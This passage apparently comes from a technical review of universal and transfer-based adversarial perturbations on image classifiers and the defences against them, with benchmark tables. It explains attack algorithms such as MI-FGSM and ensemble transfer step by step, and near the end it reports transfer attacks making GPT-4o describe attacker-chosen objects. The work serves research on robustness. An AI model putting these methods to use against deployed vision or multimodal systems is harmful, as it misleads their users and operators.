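A per-image attacker uses P on image A and Q on image B, for an average loss of 3. An attacker who must share one pattern does best with R, for an average of 2. In general, splitting a group in two can never lower the worst-case loss, because both halves could keep the pattern they had shared. If $\rho$ is the expected worst-case loss, this gives

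$$\rho_{\text{per-image}} = \rho^{(1)} \ge \rho^{(2)} \ge \rho^{(4)} \ge \dots \ge \rho_{\text{universal}}$$

Training with larger groups therefore minimises a tighter upper bound on the universal loss, provided that PGD comes close to the worst perturbation for each group. It also uses less of the network's capacity to resist perturbations that work on only one image. As in the attack of Shafahi and colleagues, the loss is capped, here once the true class's probability drops below 0.2.

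Mummadi and colleagues measured robustness as the smallest ℓ∞ size, on the 0–255 scale, at which a universal perturbation made the network misclassify 75% of images. The table gives results for ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10, three of which have almost the same clean accuracy.

| Training | Training budget | Clean accuracy | Size needed to cause 75% errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | – | 93.25% | 14.9 |
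| Groups of 64 | 4 | 93.36% | 22.7 |
| Per-image | 4 | 89.70% | 38.1 |
| Groups of 8 | 8 | 90.11% | 36.6 |
| Groups of 64 | 14 | 89.94% | 44.1 |

With groups of 64, the network became about 50% more robust without losing accuracy, and almost three times as robust when accuracy fell by a little over three points. Per-image training did nearly as well. This is hard to reconcile with the complete failure of PGD training in the game experiments. The difference in allowed perturbation size doesn't seem to explain it, since a perturbation of size 16 would have been well within the range these networks withstood.

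Mummadi and colleagues also reran the two older defences, the fixed pool and the game, and found that both had a worse trade-off between accuracy and robustness than even per-image adversarial training. An epoch took 3,118 seconds with the fixed pool and 3,840 with the game, compared with 189 for shared or per-image training. Shared training with groups of 64 still did best against the original DeepFool-based attack, although it had used only PGD in training. This is some evidence that its robustness carries over to another way of computing universal perturbations.

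On 200 ImageNet classes, the undefended network had an accuracy of 77.57% and a robustness of 8.4. Training with groups of 32 raised the robustness to 14.9 with almost no loss of accuracy, or to 25.6 at an accuracy of 72.74%. Per-image training reached a robustness of 23.9 at an accuracy of 71.84%, so here too most of the gain came from adversarial training itself and only a small part from sharing.

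All these sizes are noisy upper bounds. In one series of CIFAR-10 networks with per-image training, measured robustness rose from 55.8 to 93.3 when the training budget increased from 18 to 22, then fell to 63.8 at a budget of 26. A difference of two or three levels between methods therefore means little.

### One perturbation throughout training

Shafahi and colleagues keep a single perturbation for the whole of training and improve it a little with each batch. Their universal adversarial training solves

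$$\min_\theta \; \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} J(\theta, x_i+\delta, y_i)$$

The standard objective of adversarial training has the maximum inside the average, so every image gets its own δ. Here the maximum is outside, and all images share one. The alternating version of the algorithm processes each batch in two steps:

1. Add the current δ to the images and update the weights to lower the loss.
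2. Compute the batch's average gradient with respect to δ, move every value of δ by ε in the direction of its sign, and clip the result to the budget.

This needs two gradient computations per batch and takes about twice as long as ordinary training. A simultaneous version gets both gradients from the same computation, so it adds almost no training time. Mummadi and colleagues doubted whether a perturbation that changes so gradually could keep up with changes in the network's weights.

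Shafahi and colleagues tested the method on a wide residual network for CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 8. They computed a new universal perturbation for each trained network and ran a 20-step PGD attack on individual images. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Training | Clean | Universal attack | Per-image PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2 | 9.2 | 0.0 |
| Per-image, FGSM | 91.4 | 51.0 | 0.0 |
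| Per-image, PGD | 87.3 | 86.1 | 45.8 |
| Universal, alternating | 93.5 | 91.8 | 17.2 |
| Universal, simultaneous | 93.5 | 86.1 | – |

The universal attack reduced the alternating version's accuracy by less than two percentage points. This version was also more accurate than the PGD-trained network on clean images, and PGD training took about four times as much computation. The alternating version scored 93.3% against the original DeepFool-based attack, which was not used in training, so the gradient attack was the harder test.

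At a budget of 10 on ImageNet, keeping the perturbation up to date mattered more. An ordinarily trained AlexNet, an early convolutional network, classified 56.4% of clean images correctly and 3.9% under attack. With alternating training, these figures were 49.5% and 42.0%, and with simultaneous training, 48.4% and 28.3%. Simultaneous training therefore needed half the computation of alternating training but lost almost 14 points of robust accuracy. Universal training raised the accuracy under attack of ResNet-101, a much deeper network, from 7.2% to 74.4%.

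### Protection against per-image attacks

Resistance to per-image attacks carries over to universal ones at the same budget, but resistance to universal attacks carries over only weakly to per-image ones. In the CIFAR-10 table, networks given universal training had 17.2% accuracy under per-image PGD, compared with 45.8% for those given PGD training. The result also depended on the optimiser used to update the universal perturbation during training. When Shafahi and colleagues used Adam, a standard optimiser that uses momentum, accuracy under the universal attack was almost unchanged at 91.6%, but accuracy under per-image PGD fell to 2.6%.

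Transferred per-image attacks were much less effective. The network trained against universal perturbations was at least 90% accurate on images made to fool networks with ordinary or FGSM training, and 70.4% accurate on images made to fool the PGD-trained network. This robustness protects only against black-box attackers.

Mummadi and colleagues found a similar trade-off on Cityscapes, a street-scene dataset in which the network has to label every pixel. They compared two forms of adversarial training that reduced accuracy on clean images by about the same amount. The table shows how large a perturbation had to be for an attack to succeed. In the targeted attacks, the attacker wanted the network to label at least 95% of pixels as if the image showed a different, fixed street scene.

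| Training | Per-image, targeted | Universal, targeted | Universal, untargeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | about 3 | 19.9 | 8.5 |
| Per-image | 11 | 62.5 | 25 |
| Groups of five | 5.9 | 111.7 | 47.8 |

Shared training made models nearly twice as robust to universal attacks as per-image training did, but about half as robust to per-image attacks. The training budgets also differed, at 30 for groups and 8 for single images, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of sharing.

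Mummadi and colleagues suggest that the difference may come from what each perturbation can do to a picture. A per-image perturbation can add traces of another scene and also weaken what is already there, such as the edges of a windowsill. A universal perturbation can't weaken edges whose position the attacker doesn't know, so it has to add new structure. If so, shared training mostly teaches the network to resist added structure. The perturbations pictured in the paper fit this explanation.

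### Cleaning the image before classification

Retraining takes a lot of computation, and the user of a network may not be able to change it. Akhtar, Liu and Mian (2017), in *Defense against Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, leave the classifier's weights unchanged and put a second network in front of it. This perturbation rectifying network (PRN) takes in a picture and returns a cleaned version of the same size. It is trained so that the classifier gives the cleaned picture the same label as the unperturbed original.

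Using the PRN on every picture would slightly reduce accuracy on clean images, so Akhtar and colleagues added a detector. It subtracts the PRN's cleaned picture from the input and splits the difference into spatial frequencies with a discrete cosine transform, the method used in JPEG compression. A simple classifier then uses these frequencies to decide whether the input appears to contain an attack. If so, the main network receives the cleaned picture; otherwise, it receives the original.

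The team computed 25 perturbations for each network and norm with the original algorithm, using budgets of 10 in ℓ∞ and 2,000 in ℓ2. They used 20 for training and five for testing. Because 20 is a small training pool, they expanded it to 250 by summing random positive multiples of the existing perturbations.

On GoogLeNet, the defended system kept 96.4% of the network's clean accuracy in the ℓ∞ test. Half of the test images carried no perturbation, which inflates this figure. Other figures in the paper imply that undefended GoogLeNet would have scored about 62% on the same measure.

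Training on ℓ2 perturbations and testing on ℓ∞ ones lowered the score only to 94.3%, although the detector's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 81.3%. Changing the target network lowered the score more. A PRN trained on GoogLeNet's perturbations scored 73.8% against CaffeNet's, compared with 95.2% for one trained on CaffeNet's own.

All of these tests used the same algorithm to compute the perturbations. *Generalizable Data-free Objective for Crafting Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2018), the paper on the GD-UAP attack, tested the PRN on GoogLeNet against a GD-UAP perturbation. The PRN gave very little protection, and several simple input transformations worked better. It had resisted new patterns in the earlier tests mainly because they resembled the patterns it was trained on.

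Akhtar and colleagues did not test an attacker who knew about the defence. They acknowledged that such an attacker could compute gradients through the PRN and classifier together, and proposed keeping the PRN secret. They also expected the detector to catch stronger perturbations more easily, but an attacker who knew the defence could optimise against the detector too.

### Repairing features inside the network

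Borkar, Heide and Karam (2019), in *Defending Against Universal Attacks Through Selective Feature Regeneration*, make the repair inside the network. A convolutional layer consists of many filters, small grids of weights that slide over the picture and respond to patterns such as edges. If a perturbation $r$ changes a filter's input, the change $e$ in its output satisfies

$$\|e\|_\infty \le \|W\|_1\,\|r\|_\infty$$

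where $\|W\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the filter's weights. With a budget of 10, a filter whose weights sum to 2 can change by at most 20, and one whose weights sum to 0.1 by at most 1. This gives a ranking of the most vulnerable filters without running any attack.

To check the ranking, Borkar and colleagues added a universal perturbation to 1,000 ImageNet images, then removed its effect from the top-ranked half of the filters in the first layer. This restored most of the lost accuracy. GoogLeNet's accuracy rose from 25% to 68%, compared with 70% on clean images, and CaffeNet's rose from 10% to 56%, compared with 58%.

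In practice, a defence doesn't have the clean image, so it has to learn the correction. Borkar and colleagues add small blocks of trainable layers, called feature regeneration units, to at most six layers of the network. Each unit takes the outputs of the most vulnerable half of its layer's filters and returns corrected versions. The units are trained on clean and perturbed images with the usual classification loss, while the original weights stay fixed.

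The training perturbations all came from the original DeepFool-based algorithm or were mixtures of its patterns. Borkar and colleagues report that the defence also worked against several attacks absent from training, including GAP, NAG and a universal version of PGD, which is broader protection than the PRN showed. An attacker who knows about the units is harder to defend against, because gradients pass through them as through any other layer, and the attacker can use these gradients to compute a perturbation for the repaired network.

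### Democratic Training

Sun, Sun and Zhao (2025), in *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, start from an observation about the hidden layers. They apply the softmax function to the outputs of a layer's neurons and compute the entropy of the resulting values $p_k$:

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$$

Entropy is high when many neurons respond about equally and low when a few dominate. Images with a targeted universal perturbation had about the same entropy as clean images in the early layers, but clearly lower entropy in the deep ones. In a ResNet-50 for ImageNet, average entropy dropped from 7.1 to 5.6. With natural logarithms, those are the entropies of about 1,200 and 280 equally active neurons. The perturbation on its own also had low entropy, which fits the earlier account of universal perturbations as strong features that outweigh the image's own.

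Democratic Training fine-tunes an existing network so that no small set of features can decide the label. It needs at most 5% of the training images and no universal perturbations:

1. Take a batch of clean images.
2. Change each image within the budget, in several gradient steps, to lower the entropy of a late layer.
3. Update the weights to minimise $\alpha J(\text{low-entropy images}) + (1-\alpha) J(\text{clean images})$, with the correct labels in both terms.

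The loss weight α sets the balance between robustness and clean accuracy. Each image gets its own perturbation, so the method is a form of per-image adversarial training in which the attack lowers entropy instead of raising the classification loss. Sun and colleagues nevertheless tested it only against universal attacks.

They repaired seven convolutional networks, trained on photographs, satellite images or pictures of sign language. The main attack was the direct method from the 2020 feature study by Zhang, Benz and colleagues. On average, the share of images that received the attacker's target label fell from 79.4% to 2.8%, and accuracy on perturbed images rose from 12.6% to 69.3%. Accuracy on clean images fell by about two points, and the repair took 19 minutes.

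The results were similar for four other attacks that were not used in training. LaVAN places a visible patch over 2% of the image.

| Attack | Target label before repair | Target label after repair |
|---|---|---|
| Universal PGD | 49.7% | 0.9% |
| LaVAN | 60.1% | 1.4% |
| GAP | 63.2% | 2.5% |
| SGA | 79.0% | 2.9% |

These attacks used perturbations made for the original networks. Sun and colleagues then ran the main attack again on six repaired networks, and the new perturbations reached their target on 23.6% of images on average, and on 40.9% for the weakest network. Accuracy under attack was 48.6%. The repair still helped a great deal, but the new perturbations were about eight times as successful as the old ones.

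Sun and colleagues also designed an attack to produce the target label while keeping the entropy normal. On the ResNet-50, it succeeded on at most 0.1% of images after the repair. It did no better with the entropy goal removed, yet the main attack had reached 11.5% when they recomputed it on the same repaired network. The entropy-aware perturbations therefore seem to have been made for the original network, so the test leaves out an attacker who both knows the method and has the repaired weights.

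Untargeted perturbations were harder to stop. Their fooling rate fell from 90.7% to 30.0% on average, but was still 55.9% on VGG-19. On that network, untargeted perturbations did not clearly lower the entropy, so the observation behind the method holds mainly for targeted attacks.

The next table compares Democratic Training with other defences against targeted perturbations. The two PGD rows and the ten-perturbation row use the same number of clean images as Democratic Training.

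| Defence | Target label | Accuracy under attack | Change in clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic Training | 2.8% | 69.3% | −2 points |
| Selective feature regeneration | 1.1% | 46.8% | −2.2 points |
| Pool of ten perturbations, target known | 22.3% | 47.6% | 0 points |
| PGD fine-tuning, target known | 16.7% | 46.4% | −10.4 points |
| PGD fine-tuning, untargeted | 45.5% | 29.5% | −16.8 points |

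Selective feature regeneration blocked the target label slightly more often, but it left more images with some other wrong label. It also needed 25 precomputed perturbations, each taking over 40 minutes to compute. PGD fine-tuning did far worse here than PGD training had in the CIFAR-10 experiments of 2018, probably because the fine-tuning was brief and used only a small part of the data.

For TRADES, Sun and colleagues report 81.6% accuracy under attack and an 11-point loss on clean images. These figures can't be averages over the same networks as the rest of the comparison, because an 11-point loss would reduce those networks' mean clean accuracy to about 70%, below the accuracy reported under attack. They would fit the CIFAR-10 network, on which Democratic Training scored 86.0% under attack and lost three points on clean images.

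## Attacks that accumulate gradients, from 2017

Most of the attacks described so far need the gradients of the target network. Dong and colleagues introduced the momentum iterative fast gradient sign method (MI-FGSM) in 2017 for attackers who don't have those gradients and must rely on transfer from a source network of their own. MI-FGSM differs from I-FGSM only in that each step follows a running sum of past gradients instead of the latest gradient alone.

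### Strong attacks that transfer badly

FGSM treats the loss as linear, which is inaccurate over a distance as large as 16 out of 255, so its single step often fails even on the source network. I-FGSM almost always succeeds on the source network, but its perturbations usually transfer less well than FGSM's.

Dong and colleagues compare the two failures to underfitting and overfitting. Networks trained for the same task have similar decision boundaries around an image, but each also has its own small, irregular regions where the label changes. I-FGSM follows the gradient greedily and easily ends up in one of these regions.

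In this comparison, the perturbation corresponds to the network being trained, the source networks to the training data, and the target network to the test data. Methods that help a network generalise to new data might therefore also help a perturbation transfer to the target network. Dong and colleagues tried using momentum, which is standard in training, and several source networks, which correspond to more training data.

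### MI-FGSM step by step

The attacker chooses a budget ε, a number of steps $T$ and a decay factor μ. The running sum starts at $g_0 = 0$, the picture at $x_0 = x$, and the step size is $\alpha = \varepsilon/T$. Each round has three parts:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current picture $x_t$.
2. Divide it by its ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of its entries, and add it to the decayed running sum:

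$$g_{t+1} = \mu\, g_t + \frac{\nabla_x J(x_t,y)}{\|\nabla_x J(x_t,y)\|_1}$$

3. Move every pixel by α in the direction given by the sign of the sum:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1})$$

With μ = 0 this is I-FGSM, and with μ = 1 the attack simply adds up all the normalised gradients so far.

For example, one pixel's normalised gradients over three steps might be +0.3, −0.1 and +0.3. Real values would be far smaller, but only their signs and relative sizes matter.

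| Step | Gradient | I-FGSM moves | Running sum, μ = 1 | MI-FGSM moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.3 | +α | 0.3 | +α |
| 2 | −0.1 | −α | 0.2 | +α |
| 3 | +0.3 | +α | 0.5 | +α |
| Total | | +α | | +3α |

I-FGSM ends one step from the start, because one weak gradient in the wrong direction cancels a whole step. MI-FGSM ends three steps away. With a budget of 16 and $T = 3$, the pixel moves by 5.3 under I-FGSM and by the full 16 under MI-FGSM. (In a real attack the two pictures differ after the second step, so the third gradients would differ as well.)

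The decay factor μ sets the weight of past gradients. For μ below 1/3, the second sum in the example is negative and MI-FGSM makes the same moves as I-FGSM. With μ = 2, the first of ten gradients would count 512 times as much as the last, so later gradients would hardly change the attack's direction. Dong and colleagues tried values from 0 to 2 and found that transfer was best at about 1.

### What the normalisation does

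If a loss weight $c > 0$ multiplies the whole loss, it cancels in the second part of each round:

$$\frac{c\,\nabla_x J}{\|c\,\nabla_x J\|_1} = \frac{\nabla_x J}{\|\nabla_x J\|_1}$$

Such a weight therefore has no effect on MI-FGSM, even if it changes from step to step. A constant weight would have no effect even without the normalisation, just as it has none on FGSM or PGD.

The normalisation matters because gradients change in size during an attack. The cross-entropy gradient with respect to the true class's logit has size 0.001 when the network assigns that class a probability of 99.9%, and 0.5 when the probability has dropped to 50%. Without normalisation, the late gradients could far outweigh the early ones, and MI-FGSM would lose most of the memory of earlier gradients that distinguishes it from I-FGSM.

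A change of logit scale doesn't cancel in this way, and normalisation can't restore a gradient that rounding has already turned into zero.

### Results on ImageNet

Dong and colleagues used 1,000 ImageNet images that all seven of their networks classified correctly, so the success rate is the share of these images misclassified under attack. The ℓ∞ budget was 16 out of 255, with ten steps and μ = 1. The table gives success rates in per cent for perturbations made on Inception v3.

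| Network under attack | FGSM | I-FGSM | MI-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 (source) | 72.3 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Inception v4 | 28.2 | 22.8 | 48.8 |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 26.2 | 19.9 | 48.0 |
| ResNet-152 | 25.3 | 16.2 | 35.6 |
| Inception v3, adversarially trained (first) | 11.3 | 7.5 | 15.1 |
| Inception v3, adversarially trained (second) | 10.9 | 6.4 | 15.2 |
| Inception-ResNet v2, adversarially trained | 4.8 | 4.1 | 7.8 |

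Momentum roughly doubled I-FGSM's transfer rate but made no difference on the source network, where I-FGSM already succeeded every time. The last three networks had been trained partly on perturbations made on other networks. MI-FGSM's highest success rate against any of them was 26.1%, with examples made on Inception-ResNet v2.

Two further measurements are consistent with the overfitting explanation. As the number of steps rose from one to ten, I-FGSM's transfer rate gradually fell while MI-FGSM's stayed high. Successive steps of MI-FGSM also pointed in more similar directions than those of I-FGSM.

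But steps in the same direction also move pixels further, as in the one-pixel example. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting larger ℓ2 norm might itself help transfer. Two attacks with the same ℓ∞ budget can use very different amounts of it, and these experiments don't separate the effect of a larger perturbation from that of a better direction.

### Attacking several networks through averaged logits

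An attacker with $K$ source networks can combine their logits $z^{(k)}$ using weights $w_k$ that add up to one, then run MI-FGSM on the cross-entropy of the result:

$$z = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, z^{(k)}$$

The alternatives are to average the networks' probabilities or their losses. The choice may matter because it changes how much each network contributes to the gradient. Suppose there are two classes, and two networks give the true class probabilities of 0.99 and 0.05, so only the first still needs to be fooled. If the attacker averages the losses, the true-class gradients have sizes 0.01 and 0.95, so nearly all of the gradient comes from the network that is already wrong. If the attacker averages the logits, the combined network gives the true class a probability of 0.70, and both networks' gradients have the same factor of 0.30.

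For each row of the next table, Dong and colleagues held out one ordinary network as the target and attacked the other three, weighting them equally. The FGSM and I-FGSM columns use averaged logits.

| Network kept back | FGSM | I-FGSM | MI-FGSM, logits | MI-FGSM, probabilities | MI-FGSM, losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 45.7 | 72.1 | 87.9 | 83.3 | 81.9 |
| Inception v4 | 39.9 | 61.0 | 81.2 | 77.4 | 72.5 |
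| Inception-ResNet v2 | 38.8 | 54.4 | 76.5 | 73.9 | 70.8 |
| ResNet-152 | 35.9 | 43.5 | 69.6 | 67.0 | 65.2 |

Averaging logits gave the best transfer every time, though the choice of average mattered less than momentum did. I-FGSM now transfers better than FGSM in every row, as expected if its earlier weakness came from fitting a single network too closely.

Averaging logits with equal weights gives the networks similar influence only if their logits have similar scales. A defensively distilled network, with logits about a hundred times larger than usual, would dominate the average.

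The adversarially trained networks also became easier to fool. With six source networks and 20 steps, MI-FGSM succeeded on 23.3% to 40.3% of images, depending on which of the three was the target. However, the sources included the other two adversarially trained networks, so the attacker had access to models closely related to the target.

### The NIPS 2017 competition

*Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) describes the rules and results of a contest that Google Brain organised for the NIPS machine-learning conference of 2017. The final round had 91 untargeted attacks, 65 targeted attacks and 107 defences. Attackers submitted programs that had to perturb 100 images in at most 500 seconds without querying any defence. The organisers ran these programs on 5,000 secret images, with the maximum change to each pixel value set at random to 4,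 8, 12 or 16 out of 255, and then ran the defences on the altered images.

Dong's team, TSAIL, won both attack tracks. Its untargeted attack fooled the defences 78.2% of the time, compared with 34.6% for FGSM, the best baseline. The attack ran ten steps of MI-FGSM on the averaged logits of eight networks, four of them adversarially trained. The runner-up scored 77.7%, so momentum was evidently not the only way to reach such a rate.

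The winning targeted attack scored 40.2%, about twice the best baseline. The team used a different update, in which they divided the gradient by its standard deviation, rounded the running sum to whole numbers and limited them to between −2 and 2, so a pixel could stay unchanged or change by twice the usual step. Without normalisation, a constant weight on the loss would affect this update, because it would change which entries round to zero.

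The team saw no transfer in the targeted setting, so it attacked several commonly used public networks directly. This could work only to the extent that other entrants had built their defences on those networks or similar ones. The 40.2% is weak evidence of how well targeted attacks work on unfamiliar networks.

These scores are averages over all the defences. The winning untargeted attack succeeded on only 13.6% of images against the defence that resisted it best. The runner-up's lowest success rate against any defence was 34.1%, and no attack had a higher minimum.

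### Looking ahead before each step

Lin, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Nesterov Accelerated Gradient and Scale Invariance for Adversarial Attacks*, borrowed another training method. Their NI-FGSM first jumps in the direction of the running sum, computes the gradient there, and uses it to correct the step from the original position:

$$x_t^{\text{ahead}} = x_t + \alpha\mu\, g_t, \qquad g_{t+1} = \mu\, g_t + \frac{\nabla_x J(x_t^{\text{ahead}},y)}{\|\nabla_x J(x_t^{\text{ahead}},y)\|_1}$$

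From Inception v3, NI-FGSM fooled Inception v4 on 52.6% of images. It beat MI-FGSM at the same number of steps.

Taken literally, the formula makes the look-ahead jump negligible. An Inception v3 input has 268,203 values, so after division by the ℓ1 norm the average entry has a magnitude of about 0.000004, and the jump shifts an average pixel by less than a ten-thousandth of one grey level. Dividing by the mean absolute value instead would make the jump about as large as a normal step. MI-FGSM would behave identically under either convention because it uses only the sign of the sum, but NI-FGSM would have a meaningful look-ahead only with the mean.

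### "Scale" in SI-NI-FGSM

The "SI" in SI-NI-FGSM, the second method of Lin and colleagues, stands for "scale-invariant", where the scale is that of the pixel values. They observed that a network's loss stays about the same when all pixel values are multiplied by a factor between 0.1 and 1.3. They therefore average the gradients of five copies of the picture, with pixel values divided by 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. The copies are an easy substitute for extra source networks. With them, the transfer rate from Inception v3 to Inception v4 rose from 52.6% to 76.0%.

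The similarly named SI-PGD, from the section on distillation, concerns the scale of the logits. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability Against Defenses via Multi-Scale Transformation* (Guo, Wan and colleagues, 2025) uses scale in a third sense, to mean image resolution. Its attack blurs the picture and drops every other row, column or both, which gives seven versions. It then feeds their average gradient to MI-FGSM, so each step needs seven gradients. With Inception v3 as the source model, the attack fooled seven older defences on 32.8% of images on average, compared with 22.9% when using copies with scaled pixel values.

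Changes to the picture can matter more than the kind of momentum. Lin and colleagues computed perturbations using four ordinary networks and tested them against the three best defences from the 2017 competition. MI-FGSM succeeded on 29% to 41% of images. An existing attack that randomly resizes the picture and smooths the gradient succeeded on 75% to 85%, and adding the look-ahead and the scaled copies to it raised this to 91% to 96%.

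### Averaging nearby gradients

A single gradient describes one exact point, so it is sensitive to the small irregularities that hurt transfer. VMI-FGSM, which adds "variance tuning" to MI-FGSM, also samples gradients at random points nearby. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, write the correction as

$$V(x_t) = \mathbb{E}_{x'}\big[\nabla J(x',y)\big] - \nabla J(x_t,y)$$

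where $x'$ is a random picture close to $x_t$. The attack adds $V(x_t)$ to the current gradient before normalising. In this form the two gradients at $x_t$ cancel, which leaves the average gradient of the neighbourhood. Despite its name, $V$ is a difference between gradients and not a variance in the statistical sense.

Later methods search for flat maxima, where the loss stays high even if the image changes slightly. PGN penalises large gradients, while MEF finds nearby points where the loss is lowest and raises it there. DM-UAP, the universal attack that alters the network before each update, relies on similar reasoning. In each case, a perturbation that still works after small changes to the image or network should also work on a different network.

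### An adaptive matrix instead of the sign

The sign function throws away the size of each entry. Tao, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix*, replace it in their December 2025 attack AdaMI. They start from the fact that the sign of a number is the number divided by the square root of its square. AdaMI divides by the root of a running average of squares instead, separately for each pixel $i$:

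$$v_{t+1,i} = \beta v_{t,i} + (1-\beta)\,(g_{t+1,i})^2, \qquad \text{move}_i = \alpha_t\,\frac{g_{t+1,i}}{\sqrt{v_{t+1,i}}}$$

A tiny constant added to $v$ prevents division by zero. The values of $v$ form the diagonal of the "adaptive matrix". With β = 0, each move depends only on the sign of the running sum, as in MI-FGSM. In the one-pixel example, where the running sums were 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5, using β = 0.5 and a fixed α gives moves of 1.41α, 0.97α and 1.31α instead of three equal steps. Because moves can now exceed α, AdaMI has to clip the result to the budget.

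Tao and colleagues prove that AdaMI converges to the maximum when the loss is a concave function of the image, a guarantee that sign steps lack even on some simple problems. They argue that a network's loss may be roughly concave within a small perturbation budget. Even if it is, the proof concerns the source network, where MI-FGSM already succeeded on every image. Reaching a higher loss there does not necessarily help the attack fool another network.

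The measured gains are small. With ResNet-34 as the source and a budget of 8/255, the success rate on Inception v3 rose from 36.8% for MI-FGSM to 38.4% for AdaMI. The same change to NCS, a much stronger momentum attack, raised the success rate from 62.8% to 64.5%.

Tao and colleagues also measured how far the perturbed images differed from the originals, using the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of two sets of images. The FID was 11.7 for I-FGSM, 30.3 for MI-FGSM, 34.6 for AdaMI and 60.7 for NCS. Attacks that transferred better mostly altered the images more, although all had the same ℓ∞ budget. Some of the apparent progress in choosing directions may therefore come from using more of the budget, as Dong's team had already suspected.

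### One protocol for all methods

Papers on transfer attacks often use different networks and compare against weak baselines. Wang and colleagues reran more than a hundred methods in their February 2026 benchmark. For the gradient-based group, they made every perturbation on a ResNet-50 with an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255 and ten steps. They tested the perturbations on eight ordinary networks, including the ResNet-50 itself, and on five defences. The DiffPure defence cleans the image with a diffusion model.

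| Attack | VGG-16 | ViT (transformer) | Adversarially trained | DiffPure | Average of all 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 54.6 | 11.9 | 40.0 | 15.8 | 30.3 |
| I-FGSM | 36.5 | 7.5 | 39.7 | 8.7 | 27.7 |
| MI-FGSM | 57.9 | 14.5 | 40.6 | 13.3 | 38.3 |
| NI-FGSM | 66.5 | 15.4 | 40.8 | 12.7 | 40.0 |
| VMI-FGSM | 70.8 | 31.9 | 41.9 | 22.9 | 52.7 |
| PGN | 88.7 | 50.1 | 49.0 | 44.5 | 70.6 |
| MEF | 95.3 | 68.4 | 47.6 | 44.3 | 77.5 |

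The look-ahead adds less than two points to MI-FGSM's average, while sampling nearby gradients adds 14. Progress since VMI-FGSM has been uneven, with ten of the 21 methods listed after it having lower averages. Wang and colleagues attribute this to unfair comparisons in the original papers.

Weak and strong attacks have similar success rates against the adversarially trained network. I-FGSM reaches 40%, and the better attacks add less than ten points. The success rate counts every wrong label, so it may include many images that this network misclassifies without any attack. If so, most of the 40% for I-FGSM is ordinary error.

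The benchmark fixes the number of steps but not the number of gradients per step, and the stronger methods compute many. In tests by Tao and colleagues, NCS took 288 seconds and MI-FGSM took 21. Wang and colleagues ask researchers to report how much computation their attacks use. They also recommend saving perturbed pictures as ordinary image files before testing them, because many studies use fractional pixel values that those files can't store.

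MI-FGSM is now used mainly within other attacks. Wang and colleagues used it by default to test methods that transform the picture, alter the source network or combine several source networks. The best of these, OPS, applies many transformations and random shifts to the picture and averages 91.2%, well above any method that changes only the gradient rule.

Targeted transfer is still much harder. The highest average success rate in the benchmark is 56.6%, for a method that learns which transformations to apply and takes 300 steps. Against the adversarially trained network, that method reached its target on 0.2% of images.

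### How success grows with the number of sources

Wang and colleagues also attacked four convolutional networks together. They report average success rates over the four transformers and five defences, none of which was used to generate the attacks. MI-FGSM reached 27.7% using ResNet-50 alone, and the basic attack on all four networks reached 52.2%. MEF did better with ResNet-50 alone, reaching 69.7%, though it also computes more gradients per network.

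Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, went up to 64 source networks. They ran targeted attacks on 100 images with five target classes, a budget of 8/255 and 40 steps. The success rate on an unseen network roughly followed

$$\text{success} = a \log K + C$$

for $K$ sources. Each doubling therefore adds the same number of points. If two sources gave 30% and four gave 36%, eight should give 42%. The slope $a$ depended on the architecture of the target network, and $C$ also on the target class and the settings. The line fits with a typical error of five to six points, and it can't continue for ever, because success stops at 100%.

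Liu and colleagues also prove that the loss on unseen networks approaches its best value at a rate of $1/K$ if the sources are drawn independently at random from all possible networks. They concede that public networks trained on the same ImageNet data don't meet this condition. Only the experiments support the logarithmic rule.

The same trend held for six defended networks. Liu and colleagues report improvements of more than 20% on adversarially trained networks and more than 30% on DiffPure, using only ordinary networks as sources. They also used 12 public image encoders as sources to attack chatbots that accept images. At a budget of 16/255, GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model since replaced by newer ones, described the attacker's chosen object in 52% to 99% of pictures, depending on the object.

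Liu and colleagues didn't use MI-FGSM for most of this work. With up to 30 source networks, its combined gradient shrank almost to zero after ten steps. They attribute this to the gradients of ordinary networks pointing in nearly random directions and cancelling out. Their main attack instead favours directions that the networks' gradients share. MI-FGSM still became more successful with more source networks, but it remained less successful than the main attack.

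The logit scale could be part of the cause. Liu and colleagues describe MI-FGSM as differentiating through the sum of the networks' logits, whereas Dong's method averages them. With 30 networks, summing makes the logits 30 times larger than averaging does. When the target class leads by 1 on average, its summed lead is 30, and the softmax gradient falls to about $10^{-13}$ even if all the networks agree. Repeating the test with averaged logits would distinguish the two explanations.

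### Robust networks as sources

The choice of source networks can matter as much as their number. In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) compared ordinary and adversarially trained networks as sources. They trained 36 architectures adversarially and took ordinary versions of the same architectures from a public collection. They used eight small networks as sources and 16 larger ones as targets, and half of each group was adversarially trained.

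The MIG attack is related to MI-FGSM. At each step, it averages the gradients of 20 versions of the picture, from nearly black to full brightness, multiplies the result by the pixel values and adds it to the running sum. The perturbation budget was 16 out of 255. The table gives the remaining accuracy on 2,000 images, so a lower figure means better transfer.

| Source | Adversarially trained target | Ordinary target |
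|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained | 13.16% | 26.58% |
| Ordinary | 48.09% | 32.88% |

Attacks built on adversarially trained source networks worked better against both kinds of target, and their advantage was largest against other adversarially trained networks. The pattern also held between convolutional networks and transformers. Awad and colleagues suggest that adversarial training leads different networks to rely on similar features, so a perturbation that damages those features works on all of them.

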